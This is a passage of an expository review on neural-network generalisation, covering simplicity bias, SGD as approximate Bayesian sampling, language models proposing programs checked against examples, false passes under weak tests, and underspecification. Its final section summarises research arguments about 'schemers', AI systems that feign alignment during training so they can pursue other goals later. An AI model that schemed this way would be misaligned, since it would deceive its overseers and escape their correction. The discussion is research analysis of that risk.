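These results show that simplicity bias and good generalisation occur together, but another property of the networks could be causing the generalisation. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this by varying the simplicity bias within one architecture. They used ten-layer tanh networks on the same seven yes-or-no inputs and drew the weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation between 1 and 8. Large weights push the network into a **chaotic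 regime**, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and the functions it computes with random weights become more complex.

The networks were trained on 64 of the 128 inputs, with a variant of SGD from 1,000 starting points, and tested on the other 64. When the target function was simple, networks with a standard deviation of 8 did much worse than those with a standard deviation of 1. When it was very complex, both did badly. A learner that chose at random among all 2^64 functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

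Even the networks with large weights were strongly biased towards simple functions, since the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. This wasn't enough, because the number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If the probability of each function falls as 2^(−K), every level of complexity has the same total probability. The measured prior was nearly flat across levels of complexity when the standard deviation was 1. If the probability of each function falls only as 2^(−0.9K), the functions of complexity 120 together are about 1,000 times as likely as those of complexity 20. A learner with this prior will usually find a complex function that happens to fit before it finds a simple one.

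Peleg and Hein's experiments showed that changing the starting weights also changes how SGD behaves, so worse generalisation doesn't by itself prove that the prior is responsible. Mingard and colleagues therefore predicted SGD's results without training any networks. For each level of complexity, they averaged (1 − ε)^m, the chance that a function with error ε fits m examples, over the five most accurate functions, then multiplied this average by the prior mass. The predictions matched the main trends in the complexity of the functions that SGD found, for three targets, several sizes of training set and both weight sizes. The prior is therefore the most likely explanation for the worse generalisation in these small networks.

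On MNIST and CIFAR-10, larger starting weights and more layers also made tanh networks generalise worse. These tasks are too large to make the same prediction, so the starting weights might be affecting generalisation by changing how SGD behaves rather than by changing the prior.

### Counting where training ends

Comparing average accuracy can't show whether SGD samples the posterior, because two learners can make the same number of mistakes on different images. Valle Pérez and colleagues had already compared individual functions on their small Boolean network. Two variants of SGD found functions with roughly their posterior probabilities, with some scatter. Plain SGD couldn't fit the training data in that task.

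In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2021), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues extended the comparison to real data. The main task was to classify images of digits as even or odd, using 10,000 images for training and 100 for testing. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons from random starting weights, stopped after the first pass at which it labelled every training image correctly, and recorded its 100 test answers as a string of bits. Each distinct string counted as one function. They repeated this up to a million times to estimate how often SGD ends at each function.

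They couldn't estimate the posterior by guessing, so they used a **Gaussian process**. In a very wide network with random weights, the output is a sum of many small contributions, one from each neuron in the last hidden layer, so the outputs for any set of images follow a joint normal distribution. This distribution depends only on how strongly the outputs for each pair of images are correlated, which can be calculated from the architecture. Standard formulas then give the distribution of the outputs on the test images, given the training labels.

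In the main experiment, which used squared error as the loss, Mingard and colleagues drew a million functions from this posterior and trained a million networks with SGD. The average test error was 1.61% for the posterior and 1.88% for SGD. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples made up 99.96% of the posterior sample and 97.70% of the SGD sample. A function's probability under the posterior and its probability under SGD typically differed by less than a factor of ten. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, ways to label the test images, but a few tens of them made up 90% of each sample.

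A similar, though often looser, correlation appeared for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, for a recurrent network on film reviews, on a small set of radar measurements, and with several variants of SGD. On the digits, the agreement improved as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

### How much the agreement shows

Any accurate learner must produce functions from a tiny share of those possible. Only about 167,000 of the 10^30 labellings contain three errors or fewer, so two learners with an error of about 2% will both produce most of their labellings from this group. SGD and posterior sampling also produce the same functions within the group, which is stronger evidence that they behave alike.

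Even so, the 913 shared functions are not independent pieces of evidence. Mingard and colleagues found that some test images are much harder than others, and that mistakes on different images are roughly independent. The probability of a function is therefore close to a product of 100 separate probabilities, one for each image. If the same few images are similarly hard for two methods, the methods will automatically agree about hundreds of combinations of mistakes.

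The test can still distinguish between learners. Mingard and colleagues also tried the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical model of gradient descent with infinitely small steps in an infinitely wide network. Its average error was 1.69%, closer to SGD's than the posterior's was. But the functions sampled from it accounted for only 65.8% of the SGD sample, even though the researchers drew ten times as many samples from it as from the posterior in the main experiment. In this case, the posterior was a better predictor of which functions SGD would find than a model of gradient descent was.

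The small test sets limit the comparison, because two networks that give the same 100 answers may disagree on many of the next 10,000 images. Larger test sets are impractical because doubling the number of images roughly squares the number of networks needed. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement on other small test sets.

The Gaussian process is exact only for infinitely wide networks. Valle Pérez and colleagues tested it on networks with two hidden layers of 784 neurons, and it predicted the frequencies of different labellings very well, but only for sets of ten images. An infinitely wide network of this kind also can't learn new features, because its hidden layers effectively stay as they were at random initialisation. Mingard and colleagues (2025) expect feature learning, which they attribute to SGD, to be an important part of why neural networks beat other methods on large datasets.

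### Which posterior?

The posterior in Mingard and colleagues' main experiment differs from the one that generate-and-check samples from. They treated the two classes as the numbers +1 and −1 and used a Gaussian likelihood, which favours functions whose outputs are close to those numbers. Generate-and-check with a threshold of zero only requires each output to have the correct sign.

The difference can be large. Suppose the outputs for a training image and a test image each have variance one, and their correlation is 0.9. If we know only that the training output is positive, the test output is also positive with probability 86%. If we know that the training output is exactly +1, the probability is 98%. Many random networks that pass a sign check pass only narrowly, and a narrow pass is weaker evidence about the outputs for similar images.

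This may help explain why random fits did so well here, while Peleg and Hein's guessed networks did much worse than SGD. The amount of data also differed greatly, with 10,000 training images here and mostly 32 or fewer in Peleg and Hein's experiments. Network width is a less likely explanation, because Peleg and Hein found that SGD's advantage grew with width.

Mingard and colleagues did use the pass-or-fail posterior in their experiments with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. It has no exact formula, so they used an approximation, which may be why the two probabilities matched less closely. For the comparison with SGD, they calculated posterior probabilities only for functions that a variant of SGD had already found. These comparisons show that SGD favours functions with a high posterior probability, but not how much of the posterior lies on functions that SGD misses.

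### What the training settings change

Mingard and colleagues describe the remaining differences between SGD and the posterior as second-order effects. These are small on a scale of 10^30, but they can matter in practice. With the Adam optimiser and cross-entropy loss, increasing the batch size (the number of images used in each step) from 32 to 128 and then to 512 raised the average test error from 1.13% to 2.20% and then 2.67%. Taking larger steps at a batch size of 512 reduced it to 2.14%. But with squared-error loss, larger batches gave better results.

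These figures are consistent with Mingard and colleagues' main claim, that the prior explains why large networks generalise at all, since an error of 1% or 3% is far below the 50% of random guessing. But the error varied by more than a factor of two across the four cases, even though the architecture and training images were the same, so the posterior doesn't determine a trained network's error.

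Wrong labels made the two methods differ much more. When Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels for the digits, the average test error was 5.8% for the posterior and 13.4% for the trained networks. Functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the posterior sample but only 24.3% of the SGD sample. SGD therefore found nearly all the probable functions, but usually ended at improbable ones. Mingard and colleagues suggest that wrong labels weaken the posterior's preference for a few functions, so that other influences on SGD matter more. The two methods may also have differed in how closely they had to fit the labels, because a Gaussian likelihood tolerates some misfit, whereas SGD continued until it reproduced every label, including the wrong ones.

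### Why a downhill path might find large regions

SGD moves in small, dependent steps, so it samples a first-hit distribution, which need not resemble the posterior. Mingard and colleagues offer a heuristic explanation of why the two often agree. A function's posterior probability depends on the volume of weight settings that compute it. The probability that SGD finds the function depends on the size of its **basin of attraction**, the set of starting points from which training leads to it. If the volumes of two functions differ by a factor of 10^30, the one with the larger volume will probably also have the larger basin, even if the shape of the landscape changes some basins by a factor of a thousand. When the volumes are closer, a factor of a thousand can determine where training ends. This explanation fits the weak agreement between SGD and the posterior when the labels are wrong.

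A similar effect occurs in evolution. Far more genetic sequences produce some folded RNA shapes than others. Simulations of evolution tend to reach the common shapes first, roughly in proportion to how often random sequences produce them, and natural RNA shows the same pattern. Mingard and colleagues consider evolution a better analogy for SGD than a physical system that settles into equilibrium, because their training runs stop at the first perfect fit. Langevin methods settle into a posterior under suitable conditions, but this can take an extremely long time, and their noise has a different form from SGD's.

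### Training as a Bayesian update

A network with far more weights than training examples usually has a surface of weight settings that fit the data perfectly. Training starts at a random point and ends somewhere on this surface. *How To Think About Overparameterized Models* (Wentworth, 2021) argues that the end point is approximately a random draw from the starting distribution restricted to the surface. This would make training a Bayesian update, with the starting distribution as the prior.

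The argument needs several approximations:

1. The weights move only a short distance, so the loss near the surface is close to quadratic and gradient descent goes to the nearest perfect fit.
2. The noise in SGD averages out.
3. The surface curves by a similar amount everywhere, so that each part of it is the nearest fit for a similar volume of starting points.
4. The density of the starting distribution is about the same at the starting point as at the end point.

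Even when the first three approximations hold exactly, whether gradient descent matches posterior sampling can depend on how the starting weights are distributed. Suppose a model has two weights, and the training data require only that they add up to zero. The perfect fits then form a straight line, and gradient descent moves at right angles to it, so it ends at the point on the line nearest its start. If the starting weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, the end points follow the posterior exactly, because a point's position along the line is independent of its distance from the line. Matthews and colleagues proved in 2017 that the same is true of linear regression in general. But if the starting weights are uniform between −1 and 1, training ends in the middle half of the line 75% of the time, while random guesses that nearly fit the data fall there only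 50% of the time.

In real networks, when the surface of perfect fits is curved, guesses with a small error also form a band around it that is thicker where the loss rises slowly. Generate-and-check returns points from the thicker parts more often, but Wentworth's formula uses only the starting distribution's density on the surface. A reader objected that gradient descent can follow a highly curved path and keeps no record of its starting point, so it need not end at the nearest fit. Teney and colleagues report evidence for this concern. They started gradient descent from weights that computed a complex function, in an architecture that favours simple ones, and it did not arrive at a complex solution.

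Wentworth wrote that he hadn't seen anyone check the approximations directly, but that results like those of Mingard and colleagues need them to hold. The second claim seems too strong. Many weight settings compute the same function, so SGD could favour some of them and still find each function with roughly its posterior probability. In a later review of *Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian*, Wentworth calls the Bayesian picture a "kind-of-silly model" that turned out to be basically accurate, and says that trained weights appear roughly in proportion to their prior density. The experiments support this only for functions on small test sets, since Mingard and colleagues didn't compare the distributions of the weights.

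### Posteriors sampled by Monte Carlo

Markov chain Monte Carlo can sample posteriors for networks of ordinary width, without the Gaussian-process approximation. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel and colleagues, 2020) used this method and found larger differences from SGD than the Gaussian-process studies had, as Mingard and colleagues note. Predictions from the posterior were worse than those of a single network trained with SGD. Sharpening the posterior to concentrate on its most probable weights improved the predictions, which became known as the cold posterior effect.

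One objection was that the samplers might not represent the true posterior, because a chain can spend a long time in one part of weight space and never reach others. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov and colleagues used a method that needs much more computation because it calculates the gradient on all the training data at every step. Their posterior samples gave better predictions than standard training, without sharpening. They attributed the cold posterior effect largely to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. Predictions were more consistent across separate chains than weights were, so even these samples may not cover weight space well. This matters less if the aim is only to learn which functions the posterior favours.

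Neither study directly tests whether SGD samples the posterior. Both average the predictions of many networks, and an average usually does better than its members, whereas generate-and-check returns a single network. Izmailov and colleagues more fairly compared the posterior average with averages of separately trained SGD networks, and the posterior average still did better. But that advantage could come from greater variety among the sampled networks, so it doesn't show that a single draw is as accurate as a single SGD run.

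Both studies also use a soft likelihood, which gives more weight to a network that is confidently right than to one that is barely right. Their posteriors are therefore closer to the Gibbs posterior than to the set of networks a learner would accept if it only counted errors.

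## Language models that propose programs to be checked

Choosing a network's weights at random tends to produce the functions that its architecture makes common. When the hypotheses are programs, a language model trained on human code can make far better-informed guesses, and the search can end within five tries.

### Why a trained model needs fewer guesses

One of the test tasks in *LLM-ERM* (Singhal, Malach and colleagues, 2025) is a **parity** rule. The input is a string of up to 100 bits, and the label depends on whether the number of ones at ten particular positions is odd or even. The paper's bounds imply that a short Python program for the 100-bit version has about 103 characters, or 49 tokens (words and symbols). There are about 10^217 strings of 103 characters. Picking 49 tokens at random from the 64 kinds counted in the paper would produce this program about once in 10^88 tries.

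A language model writes one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability that depends on everything before it. The probability of a whole program is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the model gives each of the 49 correct tokens a probability of 90%, it writes the program about once in 175 tries. At 97%, it writes the program about once in four or five tries. Other programs compute the same rule, so the chance of writing a correct one is higher still.

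The model's familiarity with code explains only part of this. It helps the model avoid strings that aren't working programs, but it doesn't tell the model which ten of the 100 positions matter, and there are 1.7 × 10^13 possible choices. The model has to work that out from the examples in its prompt. It therefore draws programs from a prior already adapted to some of the data, which affects what the check can prove.

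### Learning a rule from 200 examples

Singhal and colleagues split 200 labelled examples into a training half and a validation half. They put the training half in a prompt and asked GPT-5 for a short Python function that reproduces the labels. They ran each function on the validation half and stopped at the first with no errors. If five tries produced no such function, they kept the best of the five. Every try used the same prompt, with no feedback about earlier failures.

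This method, called LLM-ERM, found programs with 100% test accuracy for every parity task, at input lengths from 20 to 100. It also learned to recognise prime numbers. It was less accurate, at 77% to 91%, when checking whether two kinds of brackets balance. One task, the parity of a string after one step of a cellular automaton (a rule that updates each bit from its neighbours), took 27 tries at length 100.

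A network with about 1.4 billion weights, trained from scratch on the same number of examples, fitted them all, but its accuracy on the parity tasks stayed near 50%. A smaller network reached only 50.7% on ten-position parity, even after training on 100,000 examples. Fine-tuning pretrained models didn't help, nor did asking a language model to label new inputs directly.

Parity is especially hard for gradient methods. On random inputs, the parity of any wrong choice of positions matches the correct label exactly half the time, even if nine of the ten positions are right. Averaging over many examples therefore provides almost no information about how to adjust the weights. Singhal and colleagues prove that, for a fixed batch size, the number of steps needed by a version of SGD that changes one weight at a time grows at least in proportion to the number of such mutually uncorrelated rules.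 A learner that treats each label as an exact equation can instead solve for the positions with ordinary algebra. Program search therefore has a large advantage on these tasks, but they suit it unusually well. On ordinary tabular data, where a short exact rule may not exist, the method was only competitive with standard learners.

The count of five tries also understates the searching, because one proposal can be the outcome of a long search, most of it on the training half. In a reasoning trace for ten-position parity, GPT-5 tried simple patterns first and then solved a system of equations. For primes, it started with rules about last digits and ended with a standard primality test. In a revised version of the paper, which renames the method LLM-PV, the model could also run code while preparing a proposal, and it reached 100% on ten of thirteen tasks. Without tools, the same model reached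 only 65% to 80% on three tasks, including bracket matching.

Both program search and SGD failed to learn the parity of a SHA-256 hash, a scrambled 256-bit summary of the input. A short Python program can compute this parity, using a standard library for the hash. That program would have passed the check immediately, but nothing in the examples suggests it, and the model didn't propose it.

### What the validation half guarantees

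Passing the training half proves little, since the model could have copied those 100 labels into a table. Passing the validation half is evidence that the program generalises, because none of the proposals depends on that half. The certificate based on the number of tries therefore applies, with N = 100. The finite-class bound is slightly tighter, because Singhal and colleagues set the limit of five tries beforehand. If a program makes no validation errors, this bound guarantees with 95% confidence that its true error is at most 4.6%.

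Their own theorem also covers searches that find no perfect program. Let q be the chance that a proposal has a true error of at most ε. If the number of tries k is large enough that (1 − q)^k ≤ δ/2, then with probability at least 1 − δ the program with the fewest errors on m validation examples satisfies

true error ≤ ε + 2 × √(ln(4k/δ) / (2m))

With five tries, 100 validation examples and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires at least 52% of proposals to be good, and even then it allows an error up to 35 percentage points above ε. The theorem is also hard to use in advance, because nobody knows q for a new task. Singhal and colleagues leave open the question of when a language model puts enough probability on correct programs.

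A separate guarantee covers a learner that tries all programs in order of length. For a 49-token program, this guarantee requires about 4,300 examples to ensure an error of at most 5%, so it doesn't explain success with 200. The amount of data still matters. With only ten examples, LLM-PV returned a parity program that fitted them all but was right on only 49.3% of new inputs. This is unsurprising, because about 17 billion choices of ten positions fit a typical set of ten examples. With 100 examples, the correct choice is almost certainly the only one that fits.

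### When the proposals depend on the examples

Feedback can invalidate the certificate. If the model is told only that its last program failed, the certificate still holds, because the message would be the same whatever the validation examples were, and the whole list of proposals could have been written out in advance. If the model is told how many of the 100 examples its program got wrong, each failure has 100 possible replies, and the bound has to cover every program the model might have written in response. Each reply adds ln 100 to the certificate, which for a success on the fifth try raises the guaranteed limit on the error rate from 6.4% to 25%. If the model is shown the failed examples themselves, it can memorise them, and only examples it has never seen provide a guarantee.

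The model's training data may also have included the examples. It does no harm if the model has already learned the rule, but memorised labels are a problem because they can pass the check in the same way as a copied table. Examples that researchers generate at random are unlikely to be in the training data, but those in a public benchmark may well be.

The result about the posterior is more robust. It holds whenever the prompt stays the same and each program is sampled independently. This is true even if the prompt includes the examples used in the check, though much of the posterior probability may then be on bad programs. The result fails if the model revises its failed programs, because each new program then depends on earlier ones.

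### Puzzles with only a few examples

ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is a harder test because each puzzle gives only a few examples, which are pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025), in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, had language models write Python programs for these puzzles. A model with 7 billion weights solved 1% of the 400 public test puzzles when it wrote one program per puzzle, and 5.6% when it wrote 6,000.

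Using half of the 6,000 tries to revise earlier programs raised this to 14.25%, so revision helped more than additional independent draws, but the gains levelled off after about 5,200 tries. Pourcel and colleagues then trained the model on its own attempts. A program that fails its puzzle correctly solves a different puzzle, the one whose outputs it produces, so failed attempts also gave them training examples. After several rounds of training, the same model solved 36.25% with 6,000 tries.

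The pooled programs of five models solved 52% of the puzzles. To choose an answer, Pourcel and colleagues grouped the programs by the grid they produced for the new input and gave more weight to programs that fitted more of the examples. At least one program produced the right grid for 57.25% of the puzzles, so in about one puzzle in twenty the selection rule did not select a right answer that was available.

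In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, Nguyen and Trinh (2026) tested their systems on 120 hidden puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI-1. Because the puzzles are hidden, a model is much less likely to have seen the answers. Their best system, a reasoning model with a tool that checks programs, scored 56.67% within twelve hours on four graphics processors. The best score reported for 2025 under the same limits was 24.03%, on a different hidden set.

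With another model, they asked for a Python program after each direct answer and ran the program on the example pairs. Programs that passed gave a second answer that was usually right. The model's score rose from 26.81% to 44.03%, mostly because of changes to how they ran the model. Those changes included longer first attempts as well as the program check, so the result doesn't show how much the check contributed.

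### Why more tries don't make an answer more reliable

Suppose that 1% of a model's programs are right and another 2% are wrong but pass the check. The acceptance probability is 3%, so an accepted program is right one time in three. In general, if r is the chance of a right program that passes and w is the chance of a wrong one that passes,

probability that an accepted program is right = r / (r + w)

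The number of tries doesn't appear in this formula. A longer search is more likely to return something, but it produces right and wrong answers in the same ratio:

| Tries allowed | Right program | Wrong program | No program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% | 97% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% | 74% |
| 100 | 32% | 63% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 33% | 67% | almost never |

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, made this point for code and measured its effect. They used two sets of small programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They accepted programs that passed a task's original tests, then used a much larger set of tests to find which of those were correct. They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

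The less often a model's first program was correct, the more often its accepted programs were wrong, in a nearly linear relationship. Some models couldn't match a single try from GPT-4o even with unlimited tries, because GPT-4o's unchecked programs were right more often than those models' accepted programs. Among ten wrong programs that Stroebl and colleagues examined by hand, one was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also converted them to integers. It passed because the original tests contained only integers.

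They also found that accepted programs were more often wrong the longer the search had taken. This seems to contradict the formula, but the formula applies to one task at a time. Easy tasks tend to drop out after a try or two, leaving the hard ones, where wrong programs make up more of the passes. Stroebl and colleagues model this with two kinds of task, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. On easy tasks, 58% of the total, 87% of programs are right. On hard tasks, 13% are right. The check accepts every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These values give:

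| Try | Searches that get this far | Share that are hard tasks | Accepted programs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 42% | 84% |
| 2 | 33% | 83% | 58% |
| 3 | 18% | 97% | 42% |
| 4 | 12% | almost 100% | 38% |

With unlimited tries, this model ends with a right program on 72% of tasks and a wrong one on 28%. With one try, it ends with a right program on 56%, a wrong one on 11%, and no program on the rest. The best limit on tries depends on how the harm from a wrong program compares with the benefit of a right one. If they are equal, the best limit is two tries. If the harm is twice the benefit, the best limit is one, and if it is ten times the benefit, it is better not to try at all. In the measurements on HumanEval, which set the harm at four times the benefit, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models tested. These figures ignore the computation used, so the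 only reason to limit tries is that wrong programs sometimes pass the check.

### How well anyone can measure false passes

These results depend on the larger test sets being right. Stroebl and colleagues note that if some wrong programs pass the larger set too, the problem is worse than they report. But if the larger set rejects correct programs, the problem will look worse than it is. On 28 MBPP tasks, the larger set rejected every program that had passed the original tests, mainly because of a fault in how it compared large numbers, so they had to drop those tasks.

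*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a later audit, found that such errors can matter a great deal. It examined 2,821 programs that had passed a weak set of tests but failed a stronger one. The audit at first classified 69% of them as truly wrong, but this fell to 48% as the auditors refined their rules. In the other cases, the extra tests had rejected correct code, used invalid inputs, expected a different convention, or run into time or memory limits. A measured rate of false passes therefore needs checking before anyone uses it to decide when to stop a search.

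### Stricter checks

Adding tests can raise the ratio of right to wrong programs among those that pass. In the example where 1% of proposed programs are right and 2% are wrong but pass, suppose that each new test rejects half of the remaining wrong programs and none of the right ones. One new test raises the chance that an accepted program is right from 33% to 50%, and five raise it to 94%. The average search grows from 33 tries to 94, because fewer programs pass. If the model takes little compute to run, the added reliability is worth the longer search.

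Adding tests helps only if they catch mistakes that the old ones missed. Users often have no tests, so they ask a language model to write them, and the model may make the same mistake in the tests as in the programs. *Verification Trap* (2026) studies this with task descriptions that contain a false premise. With 64 candidate programs per task, raising the number of model-written tests above five only slightly reduced how often the check chose a wrong program when a right one was available. The additional tests rested on the same false premise. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) therefore measures how often a check errs, and how strongly its errors are correlated across repeated calls, before deciding how many programs to generate and how far to trust the result.

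A more promising approach is to look for inputs that separate the candidates. If two programs pass every test but give different outputs on a new input that has only one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Finding such an input doesn't require knowing the answer. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) uses a language model to search for these inputs, and in one example the search showed that a program was wrong even though it had passed all of a benchmark's own tests. One well-chosen input can separate candidates better than many random ones, but someone still has to decide which program is right.

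Nguyen and Trinh applied the same idea when generating training puzzles. They kept a puzzle only if every competing rule they tested failed on at least two of the puzzle's six pairs, so that any five pairs would rule out all of these competitors. The competitors were up to eight similar rules and every rule that differed from the true one in a single step. They also rejected any puzzle that one of twelve simple shortcuts, such as copying an earlier output, could solve. Those shortcuts had solved 15.7% of the puzzles from one of their earlier generators. These checks exclude only the competitors that were tested, so another rule could still fit all six pairs and give a different answer on the next grid.

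## Behaviour on inputs unlike the training data

The check rejects a hypothesis only for its answers on the training examples. Two hypotheses may agree on every input the training source can produce but differ on other inputs. Such hypotheses always pass or fail the check together, so more data from that source can't help the learner choose between them.

### Odds that training data can't change

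The search returns an accepted hypothesis h with probability P(h)/p, so the odds between two accepted hypotheses are the ratio of their prior masses. Suppose the teacher has a prior mass of 2^−100, and a second hypothesis, with a mass of 2^−110, matches the teacher on every input from the training source but not on other inputs. The search is then 1,024 times as likely to return the teacher as the second hypothesis, however many training examples it checks. The Gibbs posterior gives the same odds, because the two hypotheses have the same error on any training set.

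A single deviant with a mass of 2^−110 hardly matters when the teacher has a mass of 2^−100, but there may be many such deviants. If there are 1,024, the search returns one of them as often as it returns the teacher.

Hypotheses that rarely disagree with the teacher are hard to exclude. One that differs on one input in a million will fit 100,000 random training examples with probability (1 − 10^−6)^100,000, or about 90%. It takes about 693,000 examples to have an even chance of excluding it. Its error rate on the training distribution is one in a million, but if a user later applies it only to the inputs where it differs, it will be wrong every time.

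The guarantees about true error apply only to the training source and to sources that resemble it. If no input is more than B times as likely under a new source as under the training source, the error on the new source is at most B times the true error. For the search with a million tries and 10,000 examples, the true error was guaranteed to be at most 0.31%, so when B is 100 the limit on the new source is 31%. If the new source produces inputs that the training source never does, no finite B exists and there is no guarantee.

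In the example with eleven cut-off rules, suppose the training source never produces the numbers 4, 5 and 6. Rules 4 to 7 then agree on every input it produces, and all four have a true error of zero on that source. However many examples the learner sees, it returns each of these four rules at least as often as any other rule, and the share of each approaches a quarter as the number of examples grows. On a new source that produces only 4, 5 and 6, the four rules have errors ranging from zero to two thirds, with a mean of one third.

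Repeating the search can reveal the problem. Once only these four rules remain, two independent runs agree on every training input but disagree about the number 5 half the time. Repetition helps only when the posterior mass is spread across different functions. If the odds favour one hypothesis by 1,024 to 1, nearly every run returns it, so the runs agree even if it is wrong.

### Equally good fits that diverge

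McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT, a pretrained language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. On new examples from the same collection, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of models gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average.

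The researchers then tested the models on sentences designed to defeat shortcuts. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether the words match will label it as implied. Accuracy on such swaps ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Guessing would give 50%, so even the best model was far from reliable. This extreme variation was confined to one of the test's six main categories, and the 100 runs were fairly consistent on the other five. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* reports a later finding by Juneja and colleagues (2023) that models relying on word overlap and models using syntax lie in separate basins of the loss surface.

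*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) named the general problem. A training procedure is **underspecified** if it can return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training source. The paper's simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long people stay infectious, so early data determine only this difference. If infections grow by 0.1 a day, β could be 0.2 with D at 10 days, or 0.6 with D at 2 days. Under the standard equations, the share of the population infected at once peaks at 15% in the first case and 1.5% in the second. In the paper's simulation, the starting value of D determined which forecast gradient descent produced.

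They also trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different random seeds, and 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that started from pretrained weights. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets:

| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
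| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Among 50 copies of ResNet-50 trained with different random seeds, accuracy varied more than ten times as much on some altered images as on standard ones, and accuracy on standard images didn't predict which copy would be most accurate on the altered ones. But pixelation lowered average accuracy by about 56 percentage points, far more than the copies differed from one another, so choosing a better seed would have recovered little of the loss.

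A small test set can make runs look more different than they are. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) estimates this effect by training two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The smaller model's error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but only 0.21 points would remain with unlimited test data. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Noise of this size can't explain a range of 0% to 66%. D'Amour and colleagues had to rule out such noise when they tested ten eye-disease classifiers on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The classifiers' performance varied more on these images than on the standard test, by more than the difference in sample size would explain.

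### Studies from 2025 and 2026

More recent work on language models finds less variation between seeds overall. In *PolyPythias* (2025), Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with nine new seeds each. Training was highly consistent across seeds, apart from a few outlier runs. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares three seeds on 3,264 combinations of grammar test and training condition. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.020, but the gap was 0.160 or more in a tenth of cases. The tests with the largest gaps tended to have low accuracy.

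Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of separately trained models. During training, the models first became more alike, then diverged sharply, and finally converged again slowly. Larger models converged again faster, and the smallest never did. Agreement was weakest on rare tokens. This would be expected under the sampling model, because few training examples can rule out a hypothesis that differs only on rare cases, but rare words may also just be harder to learn.

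Agreement between runs can also be misleading. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), researchers gave language models incomplete descriptions of programming tasks and drew ten programs for each. On one set of tasks, all ten programs behaved identically in 50.3% to 73.0% of cases, depending on the model. The models often settled on a reading that the task's author hadn't intended. Drawing more programs doesn't reveal the mistake in such cases, because the model puts nearly all its probability on one interpretation.

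### Systems that only appear aligned

AI safety researchers worry in particular about **schemers**, AI systems that behave well in training because they have worked out that doing so will let them pursue some other goal later. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, argues that ordinary training will probably produce schemers.

He assumes training so varied that a system can do well only if it understands exactly what its trainers want. A schemer and an aligned system then behave identically throughout training, so which one training produces depends on the biases of the training method. If training worked like generate-and-check, this would follow from the fixed odds of drawing each hypothesis. It also requires that the schemer never make a mistake during training that distinguishes it from the aligned system.

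Hubinger thinks learning after deployment doesn't avoid the problem, because "training" can include everything up to the first chance to do irreversible harm. The limit described earlier on a learner's total mistakes doesn't help, because a single mistake could cause that harm.

To judge which kind of system training favours, Hubinger first counts the possible systems of each kind. There is essentially one way to want exactly what the trainers want, and there are somewhat more ways to want to find out what they want and then do it. There are far more possible schemers, because a schemer can have almost any long-term goal.

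Hubinger then restates this argument in terms of description length. All capable systems need a model of the world and a way of planning, so he assumes these parts are equally long in each system. An aligned system must also specify the trainers' goal, which may be complicated, while a schemer can have the simplest long-term goal available. Schemers must reason more whenever they act, which would count against them if training favoured fast computation. Hubinger thinks a bias towards speed is too weak to rely on, because methods that favour speed over simplicity generalise badly.

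Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines several versions of the counting argument. He finds a deliberately loose version the most persuasive. In this version, there seem to be many ways for a system to become a schemer and still do well in training, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless something about training rules it out. He admits that this is "not especially principled".

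### The overfitting objection

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 sums. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers. A function that fits the training sums can give any answer to each of the other pairs. Almost all such functions are therefore wrong on almost all of those pairs, yet the trained network generalised.

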